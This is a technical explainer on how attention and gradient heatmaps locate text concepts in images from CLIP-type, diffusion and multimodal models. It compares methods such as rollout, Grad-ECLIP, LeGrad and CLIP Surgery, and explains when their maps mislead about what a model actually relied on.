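# Locating text concepts in images with attention heatmaps, and when the heatmaps mislead

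## What a text-concept heatmap is and what it can be evidence for

A text-concept heatmap is a coloured layer over an image that shows which parts a machine-learning model links to a text concept, meaning a word or short phrase such as "dog" or "water". Software uses values from inside the model to compute a score for each small square of the image, then enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the image and colours it, usually from blue for low to red for high. These heatmaps are appealing partly because a model trained only on captioned photographs can produce a rough silhouette of a dog without having been taught to outline objects.

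People use these heatmaps to find where the dog is in an image or to explain why the model answered "dog". Because of how the scores are computed, these two uses need different evidence, even though the same heatmap seems to serve both.

### From pixels to attention weights

Most of the models in question are transformers, a type of network that researchers first built for text. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the design to images almost unchanged, producing the vision transformer, or ViT. The model cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each). A learned linear map turns these numbers into a vector, the patch's token, whose length stays the same throughout the model (768 in the "Base" version, 1,024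 in "Large" and 1,280 in "Huge"). The model adds a CLS token (for "classification"), which stands for no patch, to the front of the sequence. It then adds a learned position vector to every token, because the sequence alone doesn't record which patches were next to each other. The CLS token starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the patches as it passes through the model, so that its final state represents the whole image.

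The 197 tokens now pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in the Base version. In each layer an attention step moves information between tokens, and a small network then transforms each token separately. For the attention step, the model multiplies every token by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The attention weight that token *i* gives to token *j* depends on how well the query of *i* matches the key of *j*. In the formula from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, it is

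Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all tokens. This is the softmax function. If the scaled products of one query with three keys are 2, 1 and 0, the weights come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Token *i* then receives the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

The attention weights from a token always add up to 1, so the full weight is distributed even when no patch holds anything useful. Each weight also multiplies a value vector, and the vector's length affects how much it adds to the result. A weight of 0.6 on a very short vector can add less than a weight of 0.1 on a long one.

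A layer runs several of these operations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own learned matrices. ViT-Base has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so for a single photograph the CLS token alone produces 144 grids of attention weights. A single attention map shows either one of these grids or an average of several.

Then there is the residual connection: the model adds the output of each step to the token that went in, instead of replacing it. Leaving out a rescaling, a layer computes

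z′ = z + attention(z), then z″ = z′ + MLP(z′)

where MLP is the small network that works on each token separately. A token therefore carries its old content forward whatever the attention step adds, and no attention weight records that route. The content also mixes. After one layer, the token at the position of a bird's head already holds material from other patches, and after twelve layers "the bird's head" is the name of a slot in the sequence more than of a set of pixels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head reaches. Some heads spread their weight over most of the image in the lowest layers, others stayed local there, and the reach grew with depth. They also traced attention from the output back to the pixels, printed representative examples, and concluded that the model attends to regions "semantically relevant for classification". Many later heatmaps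 come with a sentence much like that one.

### Where text meets image

A ViT on its own knows nothing of words. Three families of models add them, and they do so at different points.

The oldest of the three is the contrastive image-text model, and CLIP is the standard example. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has separate networks for images and text, and each reduces its input to a single vector. The networks are trained on batches of N pairs, with N = 32,768 in the original runs. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way, and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Text and image interact only through this comparison of whole-input vectors, so no word attends to an image patch.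 A CLIP heatmap therefore needs a further step, such as comparing the text's vector with each patch's output token to get a similarity map. Training does not directly require those patch tokens to match any text, because the contrastive objective "supervises only the pooled embedding" (*LeVLJEPA*, 2026), which is the single vector for the whole image.

CLIP's successors have tried to fix this. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) combines the patches with a learned attention-pooling head instead of the CLS token used in CLIP's vision transformers, and treats each image-text pairing as a separate yes-or-no problem. It also adds training tasks that involve location, including predicting the box around a described region and reconstructing the features of hidden patches. But *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that current encoders still struggle to match patches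 with text, and that the largest models are often worse at it than smaller ones. When patch-text matching was used to segment a standard set of images, the largest model in the earlier TIPS family scored 11.4 out of 100 for overlap with the true regions, while a smaller model trained to imitate it scored 33.5. The larger model did better on the other tasks previously reported for TIPS, so a model's general quality is a poor guide to the quality of its heatmaps.

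Text-to-image diffusion models start from random noise and remove it over many steps until an image that fits the prompt remains. Early ones mostly used a network called a U-Net, in which image positions drew on the prompt through cross-attention, with queries from the image and keys and values from the text. According to *TIDE* (2026), most leading generators now follow the design of Stable Diffusion 3, called MM-DiT, which *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) introduced. MM-DiT joins text and image tokens into one sequence and applies attention across all of it. As *Generative Models* (2026) describes it, every text token attends to every image token and vice versa, and both change from layer to layer. *Seg4Diff* (2025) divides the attention weights into four groups: image to image, image to text, text to image, and text to text. A map for "bird"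 can come from either the image-to-text or the text-to-image group. Each image token represents a square of a compressed version of the picture, not a pixel. At least in the generator Flux.1, the prompt also affects the image through a second route, which *SHIFT* (2026) describes as a single vector for the whole prompt that adjusts the computation inside each block of the network. The attention weights between words and patches don't show what the prompt does through this route.

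The third family, multimodal language models, answers questions about images in words. An image encoder turns the picture into tokens, a small bridging network converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model processes them together with the question. Text and image are combined in the language model's attention layers, where each word of the question and answer can draw on the image tokens. Early models of this kind mostly used a ready-made encoder from CLIP or a relative, as *FineViT* (2026) recounts, so the image patches have already exchanged information before they are combined with the text. In the comparisons of *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026), SigLIP encoders passed on between 196 and 729 tokens, depending on the encoder and the resolution. These tokens still form a grid, which makes a heatmap easy to draw. Some bridging networks don't preserve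 the grid. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one in BLIP-2, a "querying transformer" that gathers the image into a small set of vectors, none of which corresponds to a particular patch.

### Three claims from one picture

Imagine a photograph of a duck on a lake under a clear sky. A model has to choose between "waterbird" and "landbird", and it outputs "waterbird". Someone shows a heatmap along with the answer and points to a red area. That person may be making any of three claims:

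- (a) The named thing is here.
- (b) Attention weight went here.
- (c) The output depended on this region.

The claim about place concerns the photograph, and people can check it by outlining the duck. A heatmap's localisation is how well it matches that outline. The claim about attention concerns one step of the model's arithmetic. The attention weight is enough to establish it, provided the speaker specifies the layer, head and token the weight came from. A similarity map does not support this claim because it contains no attention weights. The claim about dependence concerns what would have happened if the region had been different. This is the model's reliance on the region, and a heatmap is faithful if its scores match it.

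Each can be true without the other two. Suppose that nearly all the waterbirds in the training photographs had water behind them, and that the model learned to identify them by the water. Water is then a spurious cue, because it correlates with the right answer in the data but isn't part of the bird. Suppose also that the heatmap shows the CLS token's attention weights in the last layer.

An image region can contain the concept, receive attention or affect the output without doing the other two. In a photo of a duck on a lake, the CLS token gives the duck's body little weight in the last layer, and the model still outputs "waterbird" when a grey square covers the duck. A patch of empty sky receives 0.4 of the weight, but its value vector is so short that covering the patch changes nothing. The lake contains no duck and the heatmap barely colours it, yet replacing it with forest floor flips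 the output to "landbird". This happens because the CLS token collected the information about water several layers earlier, and the residual connection carried it to the end of the network.

This example separates the three claims, but in many photographs all three are true of the same patches, and the heatmap looks the same in either case. Faithfulness to the model and accurate localisation also conflict here. A faithful map would highlight the lake and score badly on localisation. A map that traced the duck exactly would score very well, but would mislead anyone who took it as the reason for the model's answer. Higher localisation scores are therefore not by themselves evidence of better explanations.

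*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao et al., 2025) sorts explanation methods by the rungs of the ladder of causation used in causal inference: association, intervention and counterfactual. Reading weights or similarities from an unmodified model belongs on the association rung. Showing that the model relies on a region requires intervention, which means changing the region or the model and observing what happens to the output.

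How much of this matters depends on the use. Many users only want to locate things in an image, and for them the claim about place is enough. *VIP* (2026) and *TraceCLIP* (2026) both turn image-text models into tools that segment an image by any phrase the user types, with no further training, and *Seg4Diff* looks for the same ability in diffusion transformers. A user who wants to locate the ducks in a photo needs a map that marks the right region, regardless of what a classifier would have based its answer on.

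Auditors need more than a map that locates the concept, because they want to catch models that give right answers for wrong reasons. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) discuss this failure in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* under its usual name, Clever Hans, after a horse that appeared to do sums but was watching its questioner. If a map only shows where the duck is, an auditor who relies on it will pass a model that recognizes ducks by the water around them.

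Heatmaps have to meet a higher standard in medicine. Wan and colleagues observe that clinicians typically want an explanation of the individual diagnosis. A radiologist who sees "pneumonia" next to a red patch on a lung will naturally conclude that there is a shadow at that spot and that the model based its answer on it. If the shadow is there but the model didn't use it, the heatmap adds credibility to an answer that may have come from a marking on the edge of the film.

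Researchers have not separated these needs very well. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed research from January 2020 to early 2024 on explaining models that combine several kinds of input. It found that the evaluation of explanations was largely unsystematic and that the most common explanations used attention-based techniques, which directly support only the claim about attention.

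### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language-model researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's output before heatmaps of text concepts became common. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models that read a text with a recurrent network, which processes words in order, and then use one attention layer to weigh the words before giving an answer. They reasoned that if the weights explained the answer, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the answer. Neither held consistently. On the classification tasks, the average rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance (how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word) was between 0.08 and 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the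 output. In their best-known example, a hostile film review, the weight falls on the word "waste". A different set of weights emphasizes "was" and gives the same prediction, 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive, so the two sets cannot both identify the word responsible.

There were exceptions, such as a model that had to recognise diabetes from hospital notes. Moving its attention weights changed its positive predictions, probably because a few words in such notes are near-certain signs of the disease. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that gradients are not a definitive measure of importance.

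Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the substituted weights. A trained model learns how to compute its attention weights together with the rest of its parameters, so weights that an experimenter inserts by hand, separately for each text, do not belong to any model that exists. They were also not surprised that many different weightings of the words in a review, 179 on average, can produce the same single number. Attention may offer an explanation even if it is not the only one. On some of the datasets, attention hardly mattered. Fixing all weights as equal lowered the score for sorting news articles only from 0.964 to 0.960, and such a task cannot show much about whether attention explains a model's predictions.

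Wiegreffe and Pinter's own test was stricter. They trained complete rival models that gave the same predictions with different attention, though the weights differed less than the hand-inserted ones had. They then gave the weights to a simpler network that looks at each word in isolation. On the diabetes notes, this network scored 0.753 with the original model's weights, 0.503 with the rival's and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights evidently contained information about which words matter. On a second medical task, however, the rival's weights did just as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one wants from an explanation. Attention can supply a plausible one, meaning one that makes sense to a human reader, but the existence of rivals "should provide pause" to anyone looking for the one faithful account.

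Neither study used images, and a single attention layer over a recurrent network is very different from the 144 heads of ViT-Base, so the numbers do not carry over. One result probably does carry over. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a plain one that handles each word separately, the correlations on the same classification tasks rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. Attention weights tracked importance much better when each word's representation did not yet contain information from the other words. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), another early test, makes the related point that attention weighs intermediate representations, which may already have changed too much to be interpreted in terms of the inputs. A vision transformer mixes its tokens in every layer, so it is closer to the recurrent network, where attention tracked importance less well.

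The two sides are closer on method than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter say they see value in asking what the output would have been under different attention, but they dispute which changes count as a fair test. The same question arises when someone covers part of a photograph to find out whether a model was using it.

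## Computing heatmaps from CLIP-type models

Given an image and a phrase, a CLIP model returns a single number, the cosine similarity between the image vector and the text vector. This number isn't broken down by image patch, so making a heatmap requires choosing a method to assign each patch a score. The simplest method uses a row of attention weights, while more elaborate methods calculate how the similarity would change if those weights changed. The choice of method matters even when the heatmaps look similar, because some methods ignore the phrase.

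### Raw attention from the CLS token

In a CLIP model built on a vision transformer, the final CLS token becomes the image vector. A raw attention map shows the weights that this token gives to the patches in the last layer, as an average over the H heads:

mᵢ = (1/H) Σₕ Aₕ(CLS, i)

Software drops the weight that CLS gives itself, arranges the other 196 values in the 14 by 14 grid and enlarges the result. This requires only one run of the image encoder. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a time of about 12 milliseconds per image on an RTX 3090 graphics card.

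The formula doesn't use any text, and CLIP's image encoder receives no words, so the map is the same for "duck", "lake" and "bicycle". If a caption for such a map names a concept, the person who made the figure chose that concept.

Raw attention maps ignore the text, but this is easy to miss because they can still highlight the right object when a photograph has one obvious subject. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) compared heatmaps with annotated outlines in 4,276 photographs from ImageNet, which assigns each photograph one class. Raw attention reached a mean IoU of 43.8 out of 100, and Grad-CAM, which does use the class name, reached 44.5. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) used a harder dataset, OpenImagesV7, with 5,827 different labels and a separate heatmap for each labelled object in a picture.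 Raw attention scored 0.9 on a related measure, while the paper's own method scored 48.4.

### Attention rollout

Raw attention also starts too late, after earlier layers have mixed the patches' content. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed rollout as a way of tracing the weights back to the input. For each layer they average the attention matrix A over the heads and mix it half and half with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection:

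Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

They then multiply the matrices of all L layers:

R = Â(L) · Â(L−1) · … · Â(1)

The CLS row of R is the heatmap. Each entry is the sum of the strengths of all paths from one input patch to the final CLS token, where a path's strength is the product of the weights along it.

A two-layer model with three tokens (CLS, a bird patch and a water patch) is small enough to work through by hand. In layer 1, the bird patch puts 0.8 of its attention on the water patch and 0.2 on itself, while CLS and the water patch each attend only to themselves. In layer 2, CLS puts 0.9 of its attention on the bird patch and 0.1 on the water patch, so a heatmap of the raw layer 2 attention shows the bird patch in bright red.

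Suppose first that the model has no residual connection, so the identity matrix drops out. The bird patch reaches CLS by one path, with weight 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The water patch has two paths, one through the bird's position and one direct, which sum to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82.

When each layer's attention matrix is averaged equally with the identity matrix, the bird patch's weights in layer 1 become 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to water. The CLS token's weights in layer 2 become 0.5 to itself, 0.45 to bird and 0.05 to water. The bird patch now gets 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, and the water patch gets 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.23. The remaining 0.5 goes to the CLS token's own starting content.

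| Map | Bird patch | Water patch |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Rollout with half identity | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Rollout without identity | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The attention weights are the same in all three rows. Raw attention correctly shows that CLS put most of its weight on the bird's position, but by then the token there partly represented water. Late tokens no longer hold only their own position's content. This is a problem for every method that takes its scores from late tokens, including the text-based methods below.

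The example also shows how much hangs on the figure of 0.5. If the residual connection carries a share r of every token and attention carries the rest, the bird patch comes out ahead only when r is above about 0.44. In a real network the share depends on the lengths of the vectors that a layer adds together. Those lengths vary between tokens and between layers, and rollout does not measure them. (Some implementations add the whole identity matrix instead of half. The rows of A sum to 1, so this merely doubles each layer's matrix and leaves the picture unchanged.)

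Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward network in each layer. It counts every attention weight as support, although a patch can lower a score as well as raise it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, point out that contributions that should cancel add up instead, so irrelevant tokens are often highlighted. The heatmap still doesn't depend on the phrase. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), a mathematical study of the method, treats its output as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden states evolve.

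Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text. They trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural, then blanked out each word in turn and recorded how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes and rollout had 0.71. Rollout's advantage was smaller on a pretrained model. When they compared against gradients instead, raw attention and rollout scored 0.46 and 0.54 on the small model, but only 0.09 and 0.13 on DistilBERT, a compact language model that they had tuned to judge sentiment. They urge caution because of rollout's simplifying assumptions.

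They also offered a second method, attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and finds the largest possible flow from each input to CLS. It did about as well as rollout or slightly better. But by their formulas, flow would take on the order of 200 billion steps for a ViT-Base with 197 tokens, compared with about half a million for rollout. Flow has been used little on images.

Rollout is still used. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to the SigLIP encoder inside Gemma 3, Google's multimodal model, to show which image regions contribute to each of the 256 image tokens passed to the language model. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it for inspection models because it closely follows how the network routes information. Neither use needs a heatmap that depends on a text phrase. *GMAR* (2025) uses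 gradients to weight each attention head before applying rollout, which brings it closer to the next group of methods.

### Gradient-weighted attention

Let S be the similarity between the image and the phrase. The gradient ∂S/∂A(CLS, i) is the rate at which S changes as the attention weight from CLS to patch i increases. The gradient depends on the phrase because S does.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by its gradient, replace negative products with zero and average over the heads:

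Ā = meanₕ (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

Here ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and ⁺ sets negative entries to zero. A relevance table R starts as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it by R ← R + Ā · R. The CLS row of the final R is the heatmap. Rollout uses the same multiplication but builds each layer's matrix differently.

In the three-token example, the attention weights from CLS were 0.9 for the bird patch and 0.1 for the water patch. Suppose the gradients of these weights for the phrase "water" are 0.1 and 3, respectively. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0.09 for the bird patch and 0.3 for the water patch, so the water patch scores higher in the last layer even though its attention weight is a ninth of the bird patch's. The phrase "bird" would produce different gradients and therefore a different map.

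Cui and Fan (2026), in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, derive what the gradient contains. For the last layer's CLS row it is

∂S/∂A(CLS, i) = g · vᵢ

where vᵢ is the value vector of patch i and g is the gradient of S with respect to what the attention step hands to CLS. This one product brings in most of what rollout omits. The value vector counts with its full length, the sign can be negative, and g takes account of the later feed-forward steps because software computes it by working backwards through them. What the gradient cannot supply is the effect of a large change. It describes a slight shift of attention, and covering a patch with grey is not slight.

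The 2020 version of the method uses a relevance score where the 2021 version uses the plain attention weight. The score comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and keeps the total constant at each layer. This procedure needs a separate rule for each type of layer. The 2021 version needs only the attention matrices and their gradients, so it is easier to apply to a new model.

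Chefer and colleagues designed their method mainly for models in which text and image attend to each other, and tested it on VisualBERT, LXMERT and the object detector DETR. LXMERT has separate attention steps within and between text and image, so the method keeps four tables for it: text to text, image to image and one for each direction between them. The two cross tables start at zero because text and image have not yet mixed. When a word attends to an image token, the update credits the patches that had already fed into that token. VisualBERT runs text and image through the same attention layers as one sequence, so it needs only one table, while DETR needs three. For CLIP, a user applies only the image-to-image rule, with S as the output.

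The same method is called GAE in Cui and Fan, GAME in Zhao and colleagues, and CheferCAM in Bousselham and colleagues, so the field can appear to have more methods than it does. Its results on CLIP are middling. Zhao and colleagues checked whether the highest point of each map fell on the named object in 12,419 ImageNet photographs. It did in 47% of the photographs with gradient-weighted attention and in 14% with rollout. They attribute the remaining failures to CLIP's attention weights, which concentrate on a few patches and still multiply every score.

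Grad-CAM comes from convolutional networks, and on transformers the name covers several computations. Chefer and colleagues apply it to the attention heads of the last layer. Bousselham and colleagues apply it to the token vectors of layer 8 in ViT-B/16, which gave the best results. Zhao and colleagues use the penultimate layer, because CLIP's final patch tokens don't affect S and therefore have no gradient. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of published uses, describes a study whose formula leaves the layer, the head and the tokens unclear, so readers can't reproduce or interpret its maps.

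### The similarity map and the split by head and patch

A similarity map does without attention weights and compares each patch with the phrase directly. If zᵢ is the output token of patch i, t is the text vector and P is the learned projection that carries the CLS token into the space CLIP shares between images and text, the score is

sᵢ = cos(P zᵢ, t)

The image encoder runs once. Each additional phrase requires one run of the text encoder and 196 comparisons, so this method uses the least compute when searching one picture for many things.

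The weakness is that CLIP's training adjusted P only for CLS tokens. MaskCLIP, a common variant, therefore replaces zᵢ with the patch's value vector from the last attention layer and applies the linear maps that follow, as CLIP does with the vectors it combines into CLS. Plain CLIP similarity maps also often score the background higher than the object, a problem that the CLIP Surgery method aims to fix.

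A high score means that a patch's vector points in the same direction as the phrase's, but the CLS token may not have drawn on that patch. Zhao and colleagues' main objection is that the features in such a map are "not necessarily used in the final prediction".

Gandelsman and colleagues close this gap by taking the image vector itself apart. Because layers and heads only add to the CLS token, the contribution of attention to the image vector is a sum of pieces, one for each patch i, layer l and head h:

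c(i, l, h) = P · α(i, l, h) · W(l, h) · zᵢ(l−1)

α is the attention weight from CLS to the patch, W combines the head's value and output matrices, and zᵢ(l−1) is the patch's token as it enters the layer. Summing the pieces over layers and heads gives a vector cᵢ for each patch, and the patch's heatmap score is the dot product of cᵢ with t. Gandelsman and colleagues also subtract the average heatmap over all ImageNet class descriptions in their segmentation test, which removes whatever the heatmap would show regardless of the text.

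The sum leaves out what the feed-forward networks add directly to the image vector. Replacing all those contributions with their averages over the dataset lowered ViT-L's accuracy on ImageNet only from 75.3% to 74.1%. The same test on the attention layers showed that nearly all the direct effect came from the last four.

Gandelsman and colleagues also add up the pieces by head. Their TextSpan algorithm describes each head using a pool of 3,498 image descriptions generated by ChatGPT. It picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output across many images, removes that direction and repeats. In ViT-L, one head's top descriptions all concern colours, another's concern counting and a third's concern shapes, though many heads show no clear role. Separating the pieces by both head and patch gives the most specific maps. For a head that specialises in places,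 the direction for "Photo taken in Paris, France" highlights the patches showing the Eiffel Tower.

The split counts only direct effects, so it doesn't correct for content that has already mixed between positions. In the three-token example, it would credit the bird's position with everything CLS took from there, including the information about water that had moved in one layer earlier. In ViT-L, the four layers that matter come after twenty others in which content can mix.

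Gradient weighting and the direct split are closely related. In the last layer, ignoring normalisation and the final feed-forward step, the gradient of S with respect to α is the dot product of P · W · zᵢ with t, so α times the gradient is exactly the patch's direct contribution. MaskCLIP's score is roughly the gradient without α, or what the patch would add if CLS attended to it. In earlier layers, gradient weighting and the direct split differ because the gradient also includes effects through later layers.

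### Grad-ECLIP and LeGrad

Two newer methods keep the gradient and change what accompanies it. Grad-ECLIP scores a patch as

Hᵢ = ReLU( λᵢ Σ꜀ w꜀ vᵢ꜀ )

where the sum runs over the channels c of the value vector, w is the gradient of S with respect to the attention output at CLS, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The factor λᵢ replaces the attention weight. It measures how well the CLS query matches the patch's key, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 without the softmax. When Zhao and colleagues kept the softmax, the map collapsed into the few bright points of raw attention.

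With the looser factor, the heatmap's highest point fell on the object in 89% of the ImageNet photographs tested, compared with 58% for CLIP Surgery, the next-best method. The maps also respond to verbs. "Holding" highlights a person's hands, and "standing" highlights the legs. When the prompt is "white horse" and the picture contains only horses of other colors, the method highlights those horses, so a highlighted region doesn't show that the concept is present.

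Zhao and colleagues also asked 34 participants to guess which of two captions CLIP would score higher. Their accuracy rose from 67.6% without heatmaps to 80.0% with them. Everyone did the round without heatmaps first, so practice may account for part of the gain.

Cui and Fan object that Grad-ECLIP is a variant of the attention-based methods, because the sum Σ꜀ w꜀ vᵢ꜀ equals the gradient of the attention weight, as in the formula above. Their more serious objection is that Grad-ECLIP merges the last layer's heads into one before computing anything, so the heatmap explains an altered model. Cui and Fan work on competing methods and complain that reviewers kept asking them for comparisons with Grad-ECLIP, but Zhao and colleagues describe the same step and report that with the original heads in place, the heatmap also highlights context around the object. If the original model uses that context,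 the cleaner heatmap leaves out part of the explanation. That may not matter for finding a bird in a photograph, but it does for checking whether the model relies on the surrounding lake.

LeGrad drops the attention weight altogether. For each layer it computes a score by comparing the average of that layer's tokens with the text vector, takes the gradient of this score with respect to the layer's attention matrix, discards negative values and averages over heads and over all the tokens that attend:

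E(l) = mean over heads and attending tokens of (∇A(l))⁺

The final map is the average over layers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. According to Bousselham and colleagues, patches that draw attention regardless of the phrase have small gradients, so they appear faint in the map. In one test, their ViT-B/16 did best with only a few late layers, while larger models did better with more. The intermediate scores make the map harder to interpret, because CLIP never compares the tokens of a middle layer with a text. For those layers, the map describes a comparison that the experimenter added.

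LeGrad also works on SigLIP, by using the attention weights of its pooling head. Its score on OpenImagesV7 fell from 48.4 with a CLIP-type model to 25.4 with SigLIP, but Grad-CAM scored only 7.0 with SigLIP. On the ImageNet photographs, LeGrad reached a mean IoU of 58.7. The comparison with other methods on those photographs is not fully independent, because the figures for six older methods match those of Gandelsman and colleagues to the second decimal. For the direct split, however, Bousselham and colleagues report 40.3, while the original study reported 54.5.

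*PCLM* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods on the same CLIP model, using objects that fill less than 5% of the image. The researchers had developed none of these methods, though they were promoting one of their own. The scores below, for photographs from the VOC collection, are average precision, which is higher when a heatmap ranks the object's pixels above the rest.

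| Method | Whole picture | Nine enlarged windows |
|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 43.0 | 34.2 |
| CLIP Surgery | 37.1 | 50.8 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 35.9 | 45.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 23.8 | not tested |
| CCI, which masks clusters of patches | 11.6 | not tested |

LeGrad led on whole pictures in all four collections tested, but the ranking changed when each picture was cut into nine overlapping windows and the windows were enlarged. LeGrad probably fell because its scores were rescaled within each window. If software stretches every window's scores to the same range, a window without the object gets a red patch as bright as the one in a window that contains it. Ye and colleagues saw this when they rescaled each window's scores in their own method, which lowered its performance by 12 to 18 points.

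### Choosing a method

Most of these methods are in current use. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç et al., 2026) lists Grad-CAM, LeGrad, gradient-weighted attention and TextSpan among the methods for CLIP-type encoders. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) adapts gradient-weighted attention, Grad-ECLIP and MaskCLIP to SigLIP 2. Speed is rarely the reason to choose one method over another. The times below are in milliseconds per image. The two studies timed their methods separately, so only times within the same column are comparable.

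| Method | Phrase changes the map | Zhao and colleagues | Bousselham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw CLS attention | no | 12 | – |
| Rollout | no | 30 | – |
| Gradient-weighted attention | yes | 23 | 48 |
| Similarity map (MaskCLIP) | yes | 12 | – |
| Split by head and patch | yes | – | 263 |
| Grad-ECLIP | yes | 17 | – |
| LeGrad | yes | – | 10 |

LeGrad is a sensible first choice for finding one named thing in a photograph, with Grad-ECLIP as a check. A corrected similarity map is more practical for searching the same photograph for hundreds of phrases, because it doesn't require rerunning the image encoder or computing a gradient for each phrase. Raw attention and rollout are useful mainly for studying attention itself. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of the field, warns that both can mislead when used to explain a model's answer.

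For an audit, gradient-weighted attention on the unaltered model gives a reasonable shortlist of regions to cover up and test. The split by head and patch can then help find which heads carried the suspect information. To match words in a caption to regions of the image, *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses Integrated Jacobians, a method that scores each pair of text token and image patch separately.

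Running any of these methods again with a phrase for something that is not in the image is a useful check. If the map barely changes, the first phrase had little effect on it. If the new map also has a red patch, the colour scale may be the cause, since rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 always makes some patch the reddest. The published scores don't cover this case, because the OpenImagesV7 test and the comparison by Ye and colleagues used only phrases for things that were in the images.

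## Why CLIP heatmaps can mark the background instead of the object

CLIP's similarity maps are often inverted, so a map for "dog" may show the dog in blue (low similarity) and the lawn behind it in red (high similarity). Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at the explainability of Contrastive language-image pre-training*, measured this inversion, proposed causes for it and developed a method called CLIP Surgery to correct it. The corrected maps locate objects far better, but they come from a computation that CLIP doesn't perform when it scores an image.

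### How large the inversion is

Their measure is the mean score contrast. Software first rescales each map so that its scores run from 0 to 1. For every label present in a photograph, it then computes

contrast = average score on the object − average score on everything else

The researchers average this over the photographs of each class, then over the classes, and report it as a percentage. The result can range from −100 to 100, and a negative value means the background scores higher than the object.

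On VOC 2012, a collection of photographs showing 20 kinds of object, heatmaps from CLIP's ViT-B/16 have a contrast of −19.86, which means the background averages about a fifth of the colour scale above the object. Their mean IoU is 17.36. CLIP Surgery raises the contrast to 41.64 and the mean IoU to 55.78. The inversion also appears in the two convolutional CLIP encoders tested, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, so the vision transformer can't be the cause.

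| Image encoder | Contrast, CLIP | Contrast, repaired | IoU, CLIP | IoU, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −27.88 | 44.60 | 17.78 | 53.85 |
| ResNet-101 | −23.48 | 44.07 | 18.06 | 52.51 |
| ViT-B/32 | −24.06 | 41.15 | 17.56 | 51.14 |
| ViT-B/16 | −19.86 | 41.64 | 17.36 | 55.78 |
| ViT-L/14 | −24.42 | 34.89 | 17.24 | 54.47 |

Li and colleagues ran the same five encoders on three more datasets, and the contrast of the unrepaired maps was negative every time.

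The IoU figures for plain CLIP are suspiciously alike. *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, gives a likely reason. To compute IoU, the researchers chose the threshold that gave each map its best overlap with the object. An inverted map usually does best when the threshold is so low that the whole picture counts as the object, and the IoU then equals the share of the picture that the object fills. A score of about 17 is therefore probably close to what a blank map would get. Distinguishing an inverted map from a useless one requires the contrast score rather than IoU.

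When the group flipped the inverted maps by replacing each score *m* with 1 − *m*, the IoU for ViT-B/16 on VOC rose from 17.36 to 37.36. The original maps had separated object from background fairly well but given the background the higher scores. Grad-CAM has the same fault on this encoder, with a contrast of −14.51, while the gradient-weighted attention of Chefer and colleagues has a weak positive contrast of 6.76.

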